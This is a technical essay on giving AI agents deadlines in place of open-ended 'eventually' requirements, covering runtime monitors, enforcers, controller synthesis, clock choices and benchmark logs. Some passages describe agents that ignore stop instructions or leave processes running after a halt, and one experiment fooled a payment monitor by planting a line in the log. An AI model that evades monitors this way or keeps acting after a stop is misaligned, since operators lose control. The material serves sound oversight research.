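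Both methods depend on states that recur, so neither applies directly to systems with infinitely many states. The agent that rereads its log never returns to an earlier state, because the log keeps growing. Schuppan and Biere (2005) took up the loop-finding method for such systems in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking for Infinite State Spaces*, but the method can't cover all of them. Manolios and Trefler note that for some infinite systems, an algorithm can decide whether a safety requirement can fail, but no algorithm can decide whether a fair trace exists. A general conversion from liveness to safety would make the second question decidable too, so no such conversion can exist for those systems.

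Both methods are hard to apply to AI agents because they need a model of the whole system, and a log records only part of what determines an agent's next move. The agent's context also grows with every message, so the agent seldom returns to an earlier state. An engineer could use either method on the fixed program that surrounds a language model, which handles retries, queues and approval steps, if that program is small enough to model.

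### Is "eventually" any use on its own?

In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, Lampson (2021) argues that safety is usually what matters, because "eventually" is not very useful. People want a result within, say, two seconds, which is a safety requirement.

Many verification researchers think liveness without a bound has little practical value. In *Liveness Manifestos*, a collection of short statements for a 2004 workshop, Hardi Hungar argued that no liveness property is useful in practice, because a liveness property is useless without a bound and is a safety property with one. Parosh Abdulla wrote that engineers get little satisfaction from knowing that a program will terminate within a year. Ken McMillan thought that nobody ever wants liveness, and that people settle for it because they can't get more.

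Hungar's conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of "eventually" has to reject the first premise. There is good reason to do so, because F≤k p implies F p, which means that a system that fails "eventually" also fails every deadline. If an engineer finds a loop in which the workflow never reaches the confirmation step, the workflow fails whether the deadline is two seconds or two years, and nobody has to choose between them. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, similarly answers the objection that a program might run for a billion years before it terminates by pointing out that a program that never terminates won't terminate in a billion years either.

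A proof that an "eventually" requirement holds is less useful than a counterexample. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, grants that people want a program that finishes within 100 years, and that a proof of termination shows only that it has no infinite loops. Lampson observes that such proofs often count steps or iterations, which gives a time bound. That works for many programs, but it can't work for the agent that waits for a supervisor, because the wait has no bound.

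These benefits go to people who can analyse a design. Lamport concedes nearly everything to the critics when it comes to observing a running system. He calls it meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, because the answer would take infinitely long to observe. Edsger Dijkstra had already made this argument against fairness in the note *EWD 1013*. Schneider and Lamport (1988) replied in *Another Position Paper on Fairness* that the same argument would make termination meaningless too. The reply is fair, but it justifies "eventually" as a tool for reasoning about programs, and an operator who has only an agent's log can't use it that way.

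Defenders also argue that an unbounded requirement keeps its meaning when the system changes. If a new version of an agent splits one tool call into two, an unedited deadline of three steps becomes stricter, while F confirm is unaffected. *Finitary winning in omega-regular games* describes this independence from step size as one of the main strengths of classical liveness, but adds that requiring waits to stay within some fixed but unknown bound preserves it. So the argument supports leaving the number out of the requirement, but not allowing waits that grow forever.

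The case for keeping "eventually" is stronger for systems where no bound holds. In his manifesto, Prasad Sistla gives the example of a channel that may lose messages. If we can assume only that a message sent repeatedly will eventually get through, we can prove only liveness properties. Lamport adds that such a proof is still a useful check because it shows that only the channel can keep the message from arriving. A proof about the supervisor would likewise show that the agent itself never drops a request. But the customer may still want to know when to complain, which requires a specific time.

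The last argument is that correctness and performance are separate. Lamport holds that proving time limits complicates a model, and that engineers can usually catch slowness by testing, since they mostly care about average speed. He also notes that exactly when a timeout occurs generally affects performance, not correctness. This seems right for refund confirmations, where a late message is almost as useful as a prompt one, but it is wrong for a stop instruction. An agent that halts promptly 999 times but once keeps deleting files for an hour has failed to do what the instruction was for, even though its average speed is excellent.

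## What can monitors, tests and controllers do once there is a deadline?

With a deadline, a monitor can tell the operator conclusively that an agent has ignored a stop instruction while the agent is still running. The deadline also helps people who check logs, score test runs or design controllers. It helps less with getting the missing action done, because a monitor that detects a missing confirmation may be unable to send one.

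### Monitors that need a finite limit

Some monitors don't accept "eventually" without a deadline. One is MonPoly, which Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu describe in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (2017). It checks logs against formulas of metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that events can carry data, so a formula can refer to refund 17 and not just to "a refund". MonPoly accepts an "eventually" with a finite upper limit, such as F[0,60], but rejects plain F before monitoring starts.

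MonPoly needs a deadline because of how it reports violations. For each log entry, it lists the data values that break the policy there, for example "entry 204, refund 17", and it has no provisional verdict like "currently violated". To determine whether refund 17 belongs on the list, it needs every entry in which a confirmation would still count. With a 60-second limit and a clock that keeps advancing, there are finitely many such entries, and MonPoly delays its output until it has processed them. Without a limit, there would always be more entries to wait for. The monitor would also have to store every unconfirmed refund forever, whereas with a deadline it can delete each one once the 60 seconds are over.

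Other tools for data-carrying events have similar restrictions. Hublet, Lima and colleagues note in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* that WhyMon accepts any formula whose future operators have finite limits, while DejaVu accepts only operators that refer to the past. A DejaVu user has to restate the refund requirement in terms of the past, so that at every entry, any refund more than 60 seconds old must already have been confirmed. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty for a logic that describes physical signals, where monitors can't, in general, efficiently check formulas that depend on unbounded future behaviour during a run. A requirement that a signal recover within 10 timestamps of a disturbance avoids the problem.

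Omissions also make it easy to write the wrong formula. Basin and colleagues give the example of a policy that a manager must approve every published report within six days. If both the report and the manager are free variables, each violation pairs a report with a manager who didn't approve it. Any name could be a manager's, so the list of violations is infinite and MonPoly rejects the formula. The formula has to describe a violation as a report that somebody published and no manager approved in time. MonPoly then lists only the report, since no particular manager caused the violation. If several AI agents share a queue of refunds, a monitor can likewise identify the refund that missed its deadline, but not the agent at fault unless the log records which agent took it on.

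Someone who wants to keep "eventually" can check a finished log by giving the operator a time limit larger than the log's last timestamp, which in effect makes the end of the log the deadline. Basin and colleagues say that this often suffices, but they warn that adding the limit does not generally produce an equivalent formula and that MonPoly may report nothing until it has read the last entry.

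### The undecided end of a test run

Suppose a tester stops an agent after 40 actions and checks G(refund → F≤5 confirm), which requires every refund to be confirmed within five actions. A refund at action 35 has until action 40, so the tester can tell whether the agent met the deadline. A refund at action 36 has until action 41, after the run ends. The tester can therefore reach a final verdict on every refund except those made after action 35 and still unconfirmed when the run ends.

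How the tester counts the undecided cases matters. Suppose the tester compares two agents on 100 such runs, each with one refund at action 10 and one at action 38. A forgetful agent confirms 60% of refunds at the next action and never confirms the rest. A slow agent confirms every refund four actions later. If the runs were longer, the forgetful agent would meet the deadline 60% of the time and the slow agent 100% of the time. The table shows the agents' scores on the 40-action runs under four ways of counting.

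| Treatment of refunds near the end | Forgetful agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Count undecided refunds as failures | 60% | 50% |
| Count undecided refunds as passes | 80% | 100% |
| Leave out undecided refunds | 75% | 100% |
| Leave out all refunds after action 35 | 60% | 100% |

Only the last method gives both agents the right score. Leaving out just the undecided refunds favours the forgetful agent, because its quick confirmations near the end still count but the refunds it forgot then do not. The tester should choose the cut-off from the deadline alone, before looking at which refunds have confirmations.

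The cut-off wastes data when the deadline is long. With k = 20, the tester can use only refunds from the first half of the run, and with k = 40, none. If longer runs are feasible, it is better to let each run continue for another k actions and ignore any refunds issued during that time. Every refund from the first 40 actions then gets a final verdict.

All this applies when the tester ends the run. If the agent exits, an open refund should count as a failure, as it does when a customer chat closes for good. MonPoly treats every finished log this way by default. It adds a final entry with the largest timestamp it can represent, on the assumption that nothing happens after the log ends, so every open deadline passes. A tester who stops agents after a fixed number of actions should probably use the option that turns this off.

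### Designing a controller as a game

A designer may want software that constructs a controller from the requirements instead of checking an existing one. Computer scientists treat this as a game. The environment chooses when requests arrive, the controller chooses how to respond, and the controller wins if the resulting trace satisfies the requirement whatever the environment does.

A deadline turns this into a safety game, in which the controller only has to avoid certain states. Suppose an agent serves two customers, A and B, and can answer one of them per round. After each round, either customer may send a new request, and the agent must answer within k rounds. One answer covers everything that customer has asked so far. The state of the game is the number of rounds left for each customer, and the algorithm works backwards from failure:

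1. Mark every state in which the agent has already missed a deadline as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, whichever customer the agent answers, the environment can move the game to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new. This must happen, because there are finitely many states.

With k = 2, step 2 marks the state in which both customers have one round left, since the agent can answer only one of them. Repeating step 2 marks no other states. If A has one round left and B has two, the agent answers A, and B then has one round left while any new request from A has two. So the agent can win by always answering the customer with less time left. With k = 1, two requests that arrive together put the game in a lost state at once, so no controller can meet that deadline. The designer learns which deadlines are possible before building anything. With ten customers, for example, the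 shortest is ten rounds.

Without a deadline, step 1 has nothing to mark, because an agent that answers A forever and ignores B never reaches a state in which it has already failed. The algorithm must instead account for which states the game visits infinitely often, and that requires repeated calculations nested inside one another.

Before the game starts, the algorithm also needs a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each event, to track the requirement. Building one for an arbitrary LTL formula is difficult and can produce a doubly exponential number of states. For bounded response, the counter monitor is already such an automaton.

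Oded Maler, Dejan Nickovic and Amir Pnueli extended this approach to real-time deadlines in *On Synthesizing Controllers from Bounded-Response Properties* (2007). A formula about the future is hard to track deterministically because its truth now depends on events that haven't happened. They therefore rewrite bounded requirements to refer to the past, as the DejaVu user has to. "Every request gets an answer within d" becomes "if a request arrived d ago, an answer has come since". They also assume a limit on how many events can happen per unit of time, so that a fixed number of clocks is enough. This produces a deterministic timed automaton, from which standard algorithms for safety games can construct the controller.

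Safety games are easier to solve for a given number of states, but long deadlines create many states. Five kinds of request, each with a deadline of 100 steps, give 101⁵ combinations of counter values, or about 10.5 billion. Heim and Dimitrova's timers address this problem.

### Proving a deadline that depends on unknown delays

Sometimes a designer can't specify a deadline but knows what it depends on. *A Case Study on Parametric Verification of Failure Detectors* (Tran, Konnov and Widder, 2021) addresses this problem for an algorithm by Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg that detects crashed processes. Each process repeatedly sends "alive" messages to the others. If a process receives no message from another for a set time, it marks the silent process as suspected of having crashed. A supervising program that monitors an AI agent's "alive" messages, or heartbeat, works on the same principle.

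One requirement is that every working process eventually suspects every crashed process and goes on suspecting it. This is a liveness property. The proof assumes two limits whose values nobody knows: Δ, on how long a message can take, and Φ, on how long a working process can go without taking a step. Tran and colleagues first proved that checking two processes, a sender and a receiver, is enough to establish the requirement for any number. They then turned it into a safety property:

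1. They added a counter to the model that starts at zero when the sender crashes. It increases by one at every step until the receiver suspects the sender.
2. They found a value g, which depends only on Δ and Φ, such that the receiver suspects the sender by the time the counter reaches g.
3. They replaced the liveness requirement with the statement "whenever the counter equals g, the receiver suspects the sender".

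The counter is a ghost variable, meaning it exists only for the proof and doesn't affect the algorithm. The statement in step 3 is an invariant, something that must hold in every state the system can reach. The usual way to prove an invariant is to find a statement at least as strong that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Tran and colleagues used automatic checkers to find such statements for small fixed values of Δ and Φ, then proved versions for all values with IVy, an interactive theorem prover.

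A traditional liveness proof would use g minus the counter as its decreasing quantity. Tools that handle only safety are enough, as with Biere and colleagues' method, but here the designer also gets a formula for the delay.

They used the same method for the opposite error. The algorithm must eventually stop suspecting working processes, so it lengthens its timeout after each mistake. The invariant is that once the timeout reaches a certain value, also determined by Δ and Φ, the receiver no longer suspects a working sender. Both proofs depend on the two limits existing. If messages can take arbitrarily long, those from a working process might always arrive after the timeout.

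### Getting the missing action done

An enforcer is a program that intervenes to keep a system within its requirements. Hublet, Basin and Krstić proved in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* that every requirement an enforcer can guarantee is a safety property. Some safety properties can't be enforced, though. In their example, an enforcer can close a door or keep it closed but can only observe when someone knocks, so it can't guarantee the safety property "nobody ever knocks".

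A deadline makes enforcement possible only if the enforcer has the right powers. The enforcers that Schneider studied, the earliest in this line of research, could only terminate the system. That is enough for a limit on refunds, because terminating the agent just before it refunds $500 prevents the violation. But if the enforcer terminates an agent that hasn't sent a confirmation, the customer will never get one from that agent, which is worse than getting it late. The stop instruction is an exception, because terminating the agent is what G(stop → F≤3 halted) requires.

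For other omissions, the operator can warn the agent early, block every other action until the agent responds, or run a default action in the agent's place. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, does the first two. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks each proposed call before the tool runs. After a trigger such as a refund, it can message the agent to request the required follow-up. If the requirement has no deadline, it sends a reminder at the end of the session about anything still pending. A warning lets the agent choose the best moment and wording, but the agent can ignore it.

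ContrAgent can block tool calls that would miss a deadline. It supports rules of the form G(trigger → X tool), which require a particular tool on the agent's next action, and rejects a call to anything else. A longer deadline works in much the same way. Under G(refund → F≤5 confirm), the agent may take four other actions after a refund, but ContrAgent would reject a fifth because the agent could then no longer meet the deadline.

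Blocking can keep the agent from doing anything else, but it can't make the agent send the confirmation. ContrAgent removes rejected calls from the trace it monitors, so they don't count as actions, and an agent that keeps proposing the wrong call never reaches its deadline. The monitor reports no permanent violation, even though the customer still has no confirmation. An operator who relies on blocking also needs a time limit or a cap on rejected calls, after which a person takes over.

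Two blocking rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires the action right after a refund to be a confirmation, and another requires that same action to be an entry in the accounts. Once the agent issues a refund, it can't obey both. ContrAgent looks for conflicts by checking whether all its rules can hold together, but a session without refunds satisfies both rules, so that check alone would miss the problem. Solving a safety game would reveal it, because every action the agent could take right after a refund breaks at least one rule.

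A default action can guarantee the response. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues) describes an enforcer, EnfGuard, that keeps a queue of obligations and their deadlines. In the paper's example, a request arrives at time 0 and requires a response within 30 time units. At each tick of the clock, the enforcer only reduces the time left. If the response hasn't come when the time left reaches zero, the enforcer causes it, so the system has as long as possible to respond by itself.

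EnfGuard's rule for "eventually" requires a finite limit, because without one the enforcer would never have to act. It also requires a response that the enforcer can cause. In Hublet and colleagues' earlier work on data protection, for example, one policy gives a company 30 days to delete a user's data on request, and the enforcer can delete the data itself. Similarly, an operator could prepare a standard refund confirmation for the enforcer to send. But an enforcer can't supply a research report that the agent hasn't written, or an answer from a supervisor who is away.

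The enforcer must also be fast enough to act between two ticks. Hublet and colleagues require the interval between ticks to be longer than the system's processing time, plus the enforcer's, plus the time for two messages between them. If the system takes 200 milliseconds, the enforcer 50 and each message 300, the total is 850 milliseconds, so a clock that ticks every second works. If each message takes 400 milliseconds, the total rises to 1,050, which is too long for that clock.

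A default action can duplicate the agent's own work if the agent responds just after the deadline. This would be harmful if the action were a payment, though a second confirmation email does little harm. For refund confirmations, the best combination seems to be an early warning followed by a standard message at the deadline. For work that only the agent can do, the most useful default is probably to alert a person.

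### When live and final verdicts agree

ContrAgent can also check recorded sessions. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. During a session, a contract has one of three values:

- Idle: the environment has permanently broken the assumption, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
- Fail: the agent has permanently broken the guarantee, and the assumption may still hold.
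- Active: neither of these has happened.

A contract can be "active" before the agent has done everything required. A contract for G(refund → F confirm) can stay active for the whole session and become "fail" only at the end, if a refund is still waiting for confirmation. A contract's assumption can excuse the agent for other people's delays. If the contract assumes that the supervisor eventually answers and the session ends without an answer, the final value is "idle".

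Xiao and colleagues proved that if the assumption holds on the complete trace and the guarantee is a safety property, the final verdict is "fail" exactly when the live verdict was "fail" at some point. This result does not cover plain "eventually", because an agent can fail at the end without any earlier warning of a permanent violation.

A deadline nearly removes this difference, but a problem remains when the session ends before the deadline. ContrAgent uses LTL on finite traces, where X p is false at the last step because there is no next step. Suppose the agent has five actions to confirm a refund and the session ends after two. The final verdict is "fail", although no earlier prefix had permanently broken the guarantee. So the bounded requirement, written with X, is not a safety property in the sense the proof requires.

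The operator can fix this with "weak next", a version of X that is true at the last step. An open refund whose deadline hasn't passed then counts as a pass, and the live and final verdicts always agree if the assumption holds. With ordinary X, a refund in the last five actions can make them disagree. Without a deadline, a refund from any point in the session can cause a disagreement.

### What ContrAgent's tests measured

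Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which measures how well agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. They ran 40 tasks per setting with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. In the table, "success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out. The added time is the median per task, against a baseline of 1.96 seconds for the agent alone.

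| Method | Success | Safety | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The check took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds per call with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, and 99% of checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. So a countdown for each open refund should add no delay that a customer would notice.

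These results are for contracts in general and don't measure deadlines. The safety score depends on whether the agent avoided forbidden actions, not on whether it took required ones in time. The healthcare tasks are still relevant to warnings. ContrAgent reduced success on them from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving a message that its call had been blocked, even though it was allowed to.

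A test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, suggests that this could be a bigger problem for required actions than for forbidden ones. ContrAgent's safety score stayed at 98%, compared with 45% for putting the procedure in the prompt. But its success rate fell from 90% to 68%, because an enforcer that can only block calls still depends on the model to make the right ones.

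## What should the deadline count, and what must the log record?

The same refund can meet a deadline of five actions but miss one of 60 seconds, or the reverse, so an operator has to decide what to count before picking a number. The usual choices are wall-clock seconds, the agent's own actions, conversation turns and tokens. The table shows one refund measured in all four units. A turn here is one reply to the customer, and the tokens are those the model writes, including its reasoning.

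| Time | Event | Seconds | Actions | Replies | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Agent issues the refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:05 | Agent updates the order record | 5 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 12:00:10 | Agent asks the shipping system for an address | 10 | 2 | 0 | 170 |
| 12:01:20 | The address arrives | 80 | 2 | 0 | 170 |
| 12:01:30 | Agent sends the confirmation | 90 | 3 | 1 | 450 |

The agent misses a deadline of 60 seconds but meets a deadline of five actions, one reply or 2,000 tokens. The slow shipping system took up 70 of the 90 seconds but added no actions, replies or tokens.

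Now suppose the agent skips the address and makes six small edits to the order record, one per second, before confirming. The confirmation is its seventh action and comes after seven seconds, so the agent meets the 60-second deadline but misses the five-action one. If it made all six edits in one script, they would count as a single action and it would meet both deadlines.

| Clock | What it measures | What distorts it | Where it fits |
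|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | How long somebody waits | Slow servers and tools | A refund confirmation by email |
| Actions | How much the agent does first | Batched commands, or one very long action | A stop instruction |
| Turns | How many replies come first | Turns of very different lengths | A refund confirmation in a live chat |
| Tokens | How much text the model processes | Different ways of counting, and tools that take time but no tokens | The budget for a research report |

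### Seconds and simulated seconds

Wall-clock time is the right measure for a customer, who doesn't care which part of the system was slow, but it is a less fair measure of the agent. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, wall-clock time includes delays in serving the model, overhead from the surrounding software and time spent running tools. An agent could therefore miss a deadline it would otherwise meet because the servers were busy.

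In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of clock affects results. They gave models 50 web and game tasks in which the situation keeps changing, such as an auction about to close. In the first condition, the task kept running while the model computed, so the time that passed depended on the speed of the provider's servers. In the second, the task froze until the model acted. In the third, the task advanced one simulated second for every 64 tokens the model generated.

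At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70% of tasks with the frozen clock, 30% with the token clock and 14% in real time. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 70%, 34% and 24%. GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for fast responses, ranked third of six in real time but fifth with the token clock, so fast servers may explain part of its real-time rank.

Whether a move meets its deadline can depend on which clock is used. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 1,501 tokens and took 12.52 seconds on its first move, so it ran out of time. An action clock would have counted this long reasoning as one action. At the same speed, a 1,000-token move would have taken 8.3 seconds and met the deadline, but the token clock would have counted it as 15.6 seconds, which is over the limit.

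In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) use a different simulated clock to test agents in office jobs. The clock advances 30 seconds each time the model takes a turn, whichever model it is, so a ten-minute deadline allows 20 turns. They want a missed deadline to reflect poor ordering or judgement, not slow computation. This is a good way to compare agents, but a turn counts as 30 seconds whether the model reasons for a moment or for ten minutes, so the results can't show whether a real customer would have heard in time.

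Outside simulations, a tester can subtract some of the delay. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a "working limit" that leaves out time spent on failed requests, in queues for a model or waiting for a person. It advises testers to set an ordinary time limit as well, because a run can last much longer than its working time.

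### Actions and turns

For a stop instruction, the agent's actions after receiving it matter most. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures these by ordering an agent to halt in the middle of a server check and counting the commands it runs afterwards. The agent is considered to have stopped only if it runs none.

Server speed doesn't affect this count, but a single action can last for hours, so an operator should also require the agent to halt within, say, 30 seconds.

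Turns are harder to use because people mean different things by the word. In Inspect, a turn is one output from the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures a turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent starts working until it stops, which may involve many model outputs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile was more than 45 minutes. "By the end of this turn" could therefore mean a wait 60 times longer in one session than in another.

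In a live chat, a deadline counted in replies still makes sense. If the agent's next message must mention the refund, the customer can't receive three messages about other things first. But the count doesn't advance if the agent sends nothing, so this deadline also needs a limit in seconds.

### Token counts arrive late

Tokens are a suitable unit for the research report's deadline because they roughly track the report's cost. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes contracts that limit each agent's tokens, tool calls and time.

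The software around the agent receives a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one when the budget runs out. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. Their time limits can also be overrun, because the software checks the elapsed time before each action but not during it.

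An operator can narrow the gap by capping the length of each output. If the software counts the input before a call and sets the cap to the remaining budget, the total stays within the limit. However, the cap may cut off the output halfway through the report.

Which tokens count also matters. Suppose an agent makes ten model calls, reads a 10,000-token conversation each time and writes 2,000 tokens in all. Its usage is 102,000 tokens if everything counts, but 2,000 if only output does. Inspect allows either method, or a weighted mix. If each input token counted as a tenth of a token, the total would be 12,000. *DecompGym* (2026) notes that providers split text into tokens differently, so the same text can have different counts.

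Tokens are a poor unit for the refund deadline. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that once an agent uses tools, elapsed time is no longer proportional to the number of tokens it generates. An agent may wait an hour for a tool without generating any tokens.

### When the clock starts and stops

An operator may send a stop instruction while a tool is running. In the coding assistant that *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes, a user's message reaches the agent before its next model step but doesn't halt the tool call in progress. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code similarly reads queued messages once the running tool calls finish, whereas an interruption discards the rest of the turn's work.

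Suppose the operator sends the instruction at 12:00, a tool runs until 12:40, and the agent halts as soon as it reads the message. The agent responded at once, but the operator waited 40 minutes. Two requirements keep these delays apart:

- G(sent → F≤10s read) applies to the software that delivers the message.
- G(read → F≤5s halted) applies to the agent.

If both deadlines are met, the agent halts within 15 seconds of the operator's message. If delivery misses its deadline, the operator knows to fix the delivery and not the agent. The log needs a separate entry for each event, because nobody can tell from a single entry which part was slow.

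"Halted" also needs a definition, because an agent may announce that it has stopped while a helper agent or background process keeps working. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that surrounds a model, requires that no tool start and no model request go out after the software accepts a stop. Its tests also look for processes still running. If the software checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start after the stop, so it is safer to check before every tool start and every new request. The tests count requests by sequence number rather than timestamp, which seems wise because two events can share a timestamp, and clocks on different machines can record events in the wrong order.

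If an agent must email a customer within 60 seconds of a refund, the clock could start when the agent calls the payment tool or when the bank confirms the payment. Suppose the agent makes the call at 12:00:00, the bank confirms at 12:00:40, and the email goes out at 12:01:20. The email is 20 seconds late if the clock starts at the call and 20 seconds early if it starts at the confirmation.

If the clock starts at the call, the agent would also have to confirm a refund that the bank rejected. Starting it at the bank's response is usually better, but if the response never comes, the clock never starts, so the operator needs a second deadline for the response. The operator must also choose when the clock stops. If it stops when the agent calls the email tool, an email that fails to send counts as a confirmation.

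A log may not record these differences. In the traces Xiao and colleagues use, a tool call and its result share one position, and the result field stays empty until the tool returns. A deadline counted in actions therefore can't distinguish the call from its effect, and a deadline in seconds can do so only if the log timestamps each one separately.

For the research report, Ye and Tan start the clock when the contract becomes active, which may be some time after the user places the order. If the order sits in a queue for an hour and the agent then has two hours, the user may wait three hours.

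### What three benchmarks leave out

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked whether existing records of agent behaviour from three collections contain enough information for this kind of monitoring. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails or web pages can hijack an agent. STAC contains attacks built from tool calls that look harmless one at a time. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

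None of the three has real timestamps. They preserve only the order of events, so a monitor could use them to check a deadline of five actions but not one of 60 seconds. They also lack labels showing which actions are reversible and structured records of the system's state before and after each action.

Other information is patchy. The recipient of a payment or message is identifiable in 39% of AgentDojo runs, 58% of STAC's attacks and 6% of R-Judge's records. The object of an action, such as the file it deletes, is identifiable in a third to a half of each collection. User confirmations appear in 5% of AgentDojo runs, 16% of STAC's attacks and none of R-Judge's records. Explicit approvals appear in no AgentDojo runs, 1.2% of STAC's attacks and 0.4% of R-Judge's records.

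Better logging alone would not have produced more approvals in AgentDojo. Each run has a single user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules tell the agent to get the user's agreement before changing anything. Its conversations average about seven user messages, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives permission before the agent makes a change. The figure for STAC is 0.6%. (τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't replace the other collections.)

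They propose that every log entry have twelve fields:

- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the kind of action, the object and the recipient
- where the information came from and whether that source is trusted
- the identifier of any approval
- the state before the action and the state after it

The software around the agent already has this information when it makes a tool call, so they expect recording it to add little overhead. For deadlines, the object field could hold the refund number that matches a confirmation to its refund, and the state after the action could show whether the money moved. An operator would still want separate entries for when a message is sent and when the agent reads it, a running token count if the deadline is in tokens, and an entry that marks the end of the session.

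The source and trust fields matter because attackers can put text in the log. One of the monitoring rules flagged payments to anyone missing from earlier account data. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that made the attacker look like an existing payee, 94% of the flagged runs passed. They then changed the rule to accept only data returned by a lookup the agent had made, and none of the planted lines worked. An attacker could fool a deadline monitor in the same way if the monitor searched the log for the words "confirmation sent". The monitor should stop the clock only when the email tool returns a result for a call the agent made.

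### A time window that looks backwards

Because the three collections have no timestamps, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to try out timed rules with MonPoly. They tested three:

- The agent may export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours.
- The agent may not operate a device three times within six hours.
- The agent may carry out a command only if somebody authorised it within the last eight hours.

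MonPoly gave the intended verdict each time, so its language can express such rules. The logs were made up, so they don't measure how often real agents break them.

All three rules restrict what must have happened before an action, while a deadline restricts what must happen after a trigger. Let O≤d p ("once p") mean that p holds at the current log entry or held at an entry at most d earlier. The consent rule is G(export → O≤24h consent), which requires consent within the 24 hours before any export. The forward deadline with the same two events is G(consent → F≤24h export), which requires the agent to export the data within 24 hours of consent. Checking the two rules against the log that Kekatos and colleagues wrote for the consent rule gives different verdicts.

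| Hour | Event | Recent consent required | Export due after consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User consents | nothing to check | export due by hour 24 |
| 12 | Agent exports | allowed | deadline met |
| 48 | Agent exports | violated | nothing due |
| 50 | User consents again | nothing to check | export due by hour 74 |
| 60 | Agent exports | allowed | deadline met |

If the agent had never exported anything, it would have satisfied the consent rule but missed the deadline as soon as hour 24 passed.

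The backward rule limits how long a permission lasts. A monitor can tell whether the rule holds at the moment of the export, in time to block the export, but the rule never requires the agent to do anything. The refund version, G(confirm → O≤24h refund), would catch an agent that confirms a refund it never issued, but not one that forgets to confirm. A formula about the past can still express a deadline, as the restated refund requirement for DejaVu does.

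### Alarms without a deadline

Kekatos and colleagues also report that their monitor flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). The five rules behind this figure required an approval at any point before a risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out. The rules had no time limit, so the figure doesn't measure how many false alarms deadlines cause.

Because the logs recorded no approvals, no risky action could satisfy its rule, so the monitor flagged every one, including those the user had asked for. It flagged 79% of harmless runs in the banking tasks, where moving money is normal work, but only 11% in the travel tasks. The rules also caught 70.1% of successful attacks, again because every risky action was flagged.

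Adding information to the rule reduced false alarms. The money rule alone flagged 44% of harmless banking runs. When Kekatos and colleagues limited it to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data, it flagged 24% of harmless runs, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79% to 70%.

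## How much do verdicts depend on the number chosen?

Agent benchmarks show how much a deadline can change a verdict, because most already use one in place of "eventually". People who consult a coding benchmark usually want to know whether an agent can solve the tasks at all (F solved), but the benchmark measures whether it solves them within a chosen time limit d (F≤d solved). A run that fails at the limit may be an omission, meaning that the agent would never have solved the task, or the agent may just have needed more time. For anyone interested in ability, the second kind of failure is a false alarm. Testers can get some idea of how common each kind is by raising d and running the agent again.

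### Limits stretched up to 32 times

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer, such as setting up a web server or training a text classifier. The people who contributed the tasks to version 2.0 set time and memory limits based on their own usage, and some limits were too tight. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks to produce version 2.1. The repairs included giving each reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needed.

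They then tested 19 agents. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. Even on the repaired tasks, more than half of the failed runs ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Different harnesses ran different models, though, so these figures don't show that one harness is slower than another.

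Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits to as much as 32 times the original for some of the 19 agents, because doing so for all of them would have cost too much. The clearest effect was on comparisons between harnesses. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus-2, a simple harness that the benchmark uses as a baseline. The longer limit closed that gap, and it reduced the gap for GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 mostly makes these models slower, but the standard scores alone could suggest that it prevents them from solving many tasks.

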